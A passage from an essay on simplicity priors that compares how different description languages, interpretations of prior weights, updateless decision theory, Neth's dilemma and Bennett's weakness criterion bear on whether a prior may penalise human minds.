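| Simplest in its own language | Passes with a one-bit name for itself | Passes with a one-bit name for itself | Passes with a one-bit name for itself | One of many self-favouring machines |
| Long-run share of a random walk | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | A smaller set of machines |
| Cheap basic operations | Passes if the penalty is spread out | Passes | Passes | The operations and the limit |
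| Small size | Passes | Passes | Fails | The parts or units to count |
| Textbook design | Fails | Fails | Fails | The textbook |
| Background knowledge first | Bias fades from predictions | Bias remains for untried actions | Much of the knowledge is built in | What counts as knowledge |
| Natural human predicates, strict reading | Passes | Passes | Passes | Whose predicates count |
| Common machine and personal library | Fails as the common machine | Passes as the common machine | Acceptable in a library | The common machine and each library |

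## What a simplicity prior means if no language is privileged

Every test in the table leaves some choice open, so none picks out a single language. People who still use simplicity priors disagree about what the probabilities represent. Their answers affect whether a language that makes human minds improbable is mistaken or merely unusual.

In any description language, a prior must favor simplicity in the limited sense that all sufficiently long programs have low probability. The probabilities can't total more than one, so at most a thousand programs can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. Every program longer than all of these must be less probable than that, and beyond some greater length every program must have a probability below one in a million. But up to any finite length, longer programs can still be more probable than shorter ones. The rule would hold even if the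 probabilities were shuffled at random among the programs, so it is far too weak to settle what a particular person wants.

### An objective simplicity

Simplicity realists think that some hypotheses are objectively simpler than others, and that our languages capture this with varying accuracy. For a realist, V is a bad language because it measures simplicity inaccurately, much as a warped ruler mismeasures length.

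The best argument for realism is that some priors seem plainly wrong. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who gives a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On some universal machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. Unlimited evidence would change the friend's mind, but Matolcsi has to decide now whether to go in, and wants a better reply than that the friend uses a different machine. A realist can reply that the friend's machine misrepresents how simple the hypothesis is.

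Realism would also explain why roughly the same physical laws are simple in different widely used programming languages. However, people with similar brains designed all those languages, so this overlap might exist even if there were no objective simplicity.

The main difficulty is finding out what the objective standard is. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai (2009) considers a version in which the weights measure how real each possible world is. Dai objects that before observing anything, we know nothing about the process that would make some worlds more real than others. Even if one account of Anna's weekends is objectively simpler, nothing she does could show us which. A realist could spread their belief over many candidate languages, but infinitely many candidates can't all get equal shares. They would need a prior over languages, which raises the original question again.

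### Choosing a language to suit the world

A less ambitious answer is to choose a language in which the world as we know it has a short description. The known laws of physics seem to fit into a fairly short Python program, so Python is a sensible choice. Given enough evidence, someone who started with a worse language would end up making similar predictions. Tailoring the language lets them make those predictions sooner, and does no harm if they use it only to predict new observations.

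As with the brain machine, the objection is that a tailored prior already contains evidence. Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, calls it "cheating" to start with a prior that covers only mathematically simple worlds. Such a prior became appealing because people had already seen physics experiments succeed, and nobody came up with it "floating in the void". Matolcsi imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that the world is full of spirits and miracles, and explaining why it is nevertheless just. Someone with the tailored prior would have to walk away, having already chosen to consider only simple worlds. It would be better to start with a broader prior and explicitly count the experiments as evidence against spirits.

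Perhaps evolution did the tailoring by building useful expectations into our genes. Dai replies that we can trust those expectations only if evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating. In that case evolution had a prior too, and we can ask where that prior came from.

Tailoring the language to the world as we know it also doesn't settle the choice most relevant to minds, because that world includes both physical laws, which are easier to describe in Python, and quarrels, which are easier to describe in English.

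### Weights as degrees of care

Dai leans towards the interpretation that replaced UDASSA, in which all possible worlds are real and the prior's weights express how much a person cares about each one. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but anyone who inspects a universal prior can work out which machine was used to define it, and Dai asks where that information came from. The question is awkward if the weights are beliefs, but less so if they are values, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

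The mathematics permits this reading because expected utility multiplies each world's weight by the value of what happens there:

expected utility = Σ (weight of world) × (value of the outcome in that world)

If we halve a world's weight and double the value of everything in it, every choice stays the same. We therefore can't tell from someone's choices whether they think a world is unlikely or care little about it.

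The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant has proposed caring about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their laws. Matolcsi notes that this gives essentially the same weights as Solomonoff's prior. Someone with these weights plans for the sun to rise because they care more about the simple worlds in which it does.

Matolcsi accepts that the weights express care but finds simplicity no more compelling than drama. We could give a weight of one half to the most dramatic universe, a quarter to the next, and so on. Matolcsi puts only 0.1 per cent of the total on mathematically simple worlds, yet still acts mostly as if the world were simple. In a dramatic world, there is no reason for every object to fall with the same acceleration. An agent who sees that they do can help dramatic worlds only if such a world looks simple for some obscure reason. Matolcsi gives stories of this kind a weight of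 0.1 per cent, then cuts it to a quarter because they are contrived. The other worlds then contribute

0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00025,

compared with 0.001 for the simple worlds, or about a fifth of the total. Matolcsi later reduces this to about one per cent, mainly because it is so hard to know what would help a world that isn't what it seems. The figures are admittedly made up, but they show that someone who cares little about simplicity for its own sake may still have good reason to act on ordinary physics.

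The caring view's main difficulty is wishful thinking. A commenter on Dai's essay asks why anyone should care about worlds where things go badly when they could choose to care only about those where everything works out. Dai answers that people don't care that way. If someone proved that all possible worlds were real, few of us would put all our money into lottery tickets. This seems to describe people correctly, but it doesn't show that someone who did buy the tickets would be making a mistake.

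On the caring view, a person who uses a language that penalises human minds also has no false beliefs. They care very little about worlds with people in them, and we can object to that only on moral grounds. The view also doesn't help with competing accounts of Anna's motives if those accounts describe the same world, because then there is only one world to care about.

The essay *PSA* (2026) suggests doing without weights. We would count every computation that leads to our present observations, using numbers in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, and then find what fraction continue in each way. But the result depends on the order of counting. Suppose infinitely many computations continue with rain and infinitely many with sun. The fraction that continue with rain is one half if we list the two kinds alternately, but two thirds if we list two rainy ones for every sunny one.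 The essay acknowledges this problem and suggests that the only principled order may come from a universal machine, which would bring back the choice of language.

### Policies that never update

Caring weights matter most in updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An ordinary Bayesian agent stops considering worlds that conflict with what it has observed. An updateless agent keeps its original weights for good. It chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the situation it is in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as

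EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over possible histories E,

where M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to history E if it adopts policy f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The agent adopts the policy with the highest total.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and somebody tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for its $100. On tails, they give it $10,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on heads. If the predictions are always right, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, whereas an agent that updated would keep its money.

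An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, since its policy can assign different actions to different observations. In another of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colours of balls as they come out of an urn, and the best policy gives the same predictions as Bayes' rule. The original weights matter when an action chosen in one world also affects another.

Suppose a machine looks after a valley and has one store of fuel. In the peopled world, it meets villagers cut off by a flood, and giving them the fuel is worth 10 points. In the empty world, there is only a forest, and a perfect predictor saves it if the machine would have kept the fuel from the villagers. Saving the forest is also worth 10 points.

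In language A, the peopled world takes 1,000 bits and the empty one 1,002, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. Language B adds four bits to any world that contains human-like agents, which reverses the ratio. (V couldn't do this, because it penalised only bare transcripts.) Leaving out all other worlds, the scores are:

| Language | Weight of peopled world | Weight of empty world | Giving the fuel | Keeping it |
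|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |

The machine gives the villagers the fuel with language A but not with language B, even though it can see them and is certain which world it is in. A Bayesian agent that had seen the villagers would give them the fuel with either language.

If B's penalty were 100 bits, the machine would help only if the fuel were worth at least 2^98 times as much to the villagers as the forest was worth. A hundred letters of typing could cancel a penalty of that size for an agent that updates, but no amount of evidence changes an updateless agent's weights. The penalty is harmless only when the choice affects nothing in the empty world. Giving the fuel then scores more than keeping it, however little weight the peopled world has.

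### Neth's dilemma

None of this worries people who want a universal prior only for prediction and expect differences between languages to disappear as evidence accumulates, but Neth's dilemma is aimed at them. Defenders of Solomonoff's method respond to its dependence on language by pointing out that different universal priors converge, and to its uncomputability by pointing out that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because the approximations don't have to converge.

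Every computable predictor p does badly on the sequence in which each bit is the one to which p assigns the lower probability, or 0 if p assigns both the same probability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this construction in 1963. A program can generate the sequence by running p. Since p never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, it assigns the whole sequence probability zero.

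A different predictor may give that same sequence a fairly high probability. For example, if p treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, Putnam's construction gives an endless run of zeros. Suppose a second predictor starts with a probability of one half that every bit is zero and one half that the bits are coin tosses. After ten zeros, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 99.9 per cent, while p still gives it zero. If the zeros continue, the disagreement grows towards the maximum. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers this kind of case. If one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards total disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

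Limiting the length of the programs considered could make a removable bias against human minds permanent. Suppose two people approximate the universal prior by trying only programs of up to a million bits. One uses U, and the other uses V with a penalty of two million bits. The search on U can find programs that print human transcripts. On V, any such program begins with a prefix of more than two million bits, so the search misses them all and assigns every human transcript a probability of zero. Enough evidence could cancel the penalty under the full universal prior on V, but not under this approximation, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

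If we require all acceptable approximations to agree about what is impossible, they must all rule out the same computable sequence, because each has to rule out at least one. The method could then no longer learn every computable pattern, which was its main attraction. Keeping the exact, uncomputable prior preserves convergence, but nobody can use it, and no computable substitute has the same long-run guarantees.

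Neth considers the reply that a person's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. This would avoid the dilemma if someone could have an uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that any physical agent can, because it seems plausible that such agents can only represent and act on computable priors.

Letting the search run longer after each observation doesn't help either. If the schedule for extending the search is computable, the whole procedure is still a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction applies to it.

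A better reply is that the troublesome sequences may be rare. To produce one for a sophisticated predictor, a process would have to compute each prediction and then do the opposite. We have no reason to think the weather does this, but an opponent in a game might. Even if these sequences are rare, two approximations could still disagree about everything else. Neth adds that the dilemma doesn't threaten people who already think a prior reflects personal assumptions, because they never expected everyone to converge.

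### Preferring the weakest hypothesis

Another response is to stop measuring the length of hypotheses. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that length is a property of a hypothesis's form, while success at prediction depends on what the hypothesis allows. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, Bennett would choose the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least. This rule doesn't automatically select "anything can happen", because a hypothesis has to exclude the wrong answers in the examples. In Bennett's earlier experiments, choosing weak hypotheses instead of short ones improved the rate of correct generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent.

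In Bennett's formal model, a fact is the set of states of the world in which it holds. A vocabulary is a chosen collection of facts, and a statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold at once. A statement's length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain all of those facts, including the statement itself.

Bennett uses this model to show that complexity depends on the interpreter. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, then for any long statement there is a single fact that holds in exactly the same states, so everything can have a description of length one. Differences in length appear only when the vocabulary is limited. Bennett thinks short hypotheses usually do well because evolution and engineers favour vocabularies in which weak, widely useful constraints have short forms, so shortness would correlate with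 success without causing it.

But weakness also depends on the vocabulary. For example, a town has a four-day week, Monday to Thursday. The shop is open on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and the bus runs on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday.

| Vocabulary | Weakness of "the shop is open" | Weakness of "the bus runs" |
|---|---|---|
| Shop and bus | 2 | 2 |
| Shop, bus and "market day" (Tuesday only) | 3 | 2 |
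| Shop, bus and "school day" (Wednesday only) | 2 | 3 |

Adding "market day" to the vocabulary makes "the shop is open" the weaker statement, because it can be combined with the new term and "the bus runs" can't. Adding "school day" instead makes "the bus runs" the weaker statement, although the timetable hasn't changed.

Bennett's argument that weakness is the best guide has the same limitation, since it assumes that every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely. Using every possible fact as the vocabulary doesn't solve the problem. With infinitely many states, as Bennett assumes, every statement of finite length is included in equally many others, so weakness can't rank them.

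If the vocabulary covers only what Anna does, "she wants to run but gets lazy" and "she wants nothing" allow exactly the same behaviour, so they are equally weak even if their description lengths differ. To separate them by weakness, someone would have to add words for wants, and the choice of words could decide which account came out weaker.
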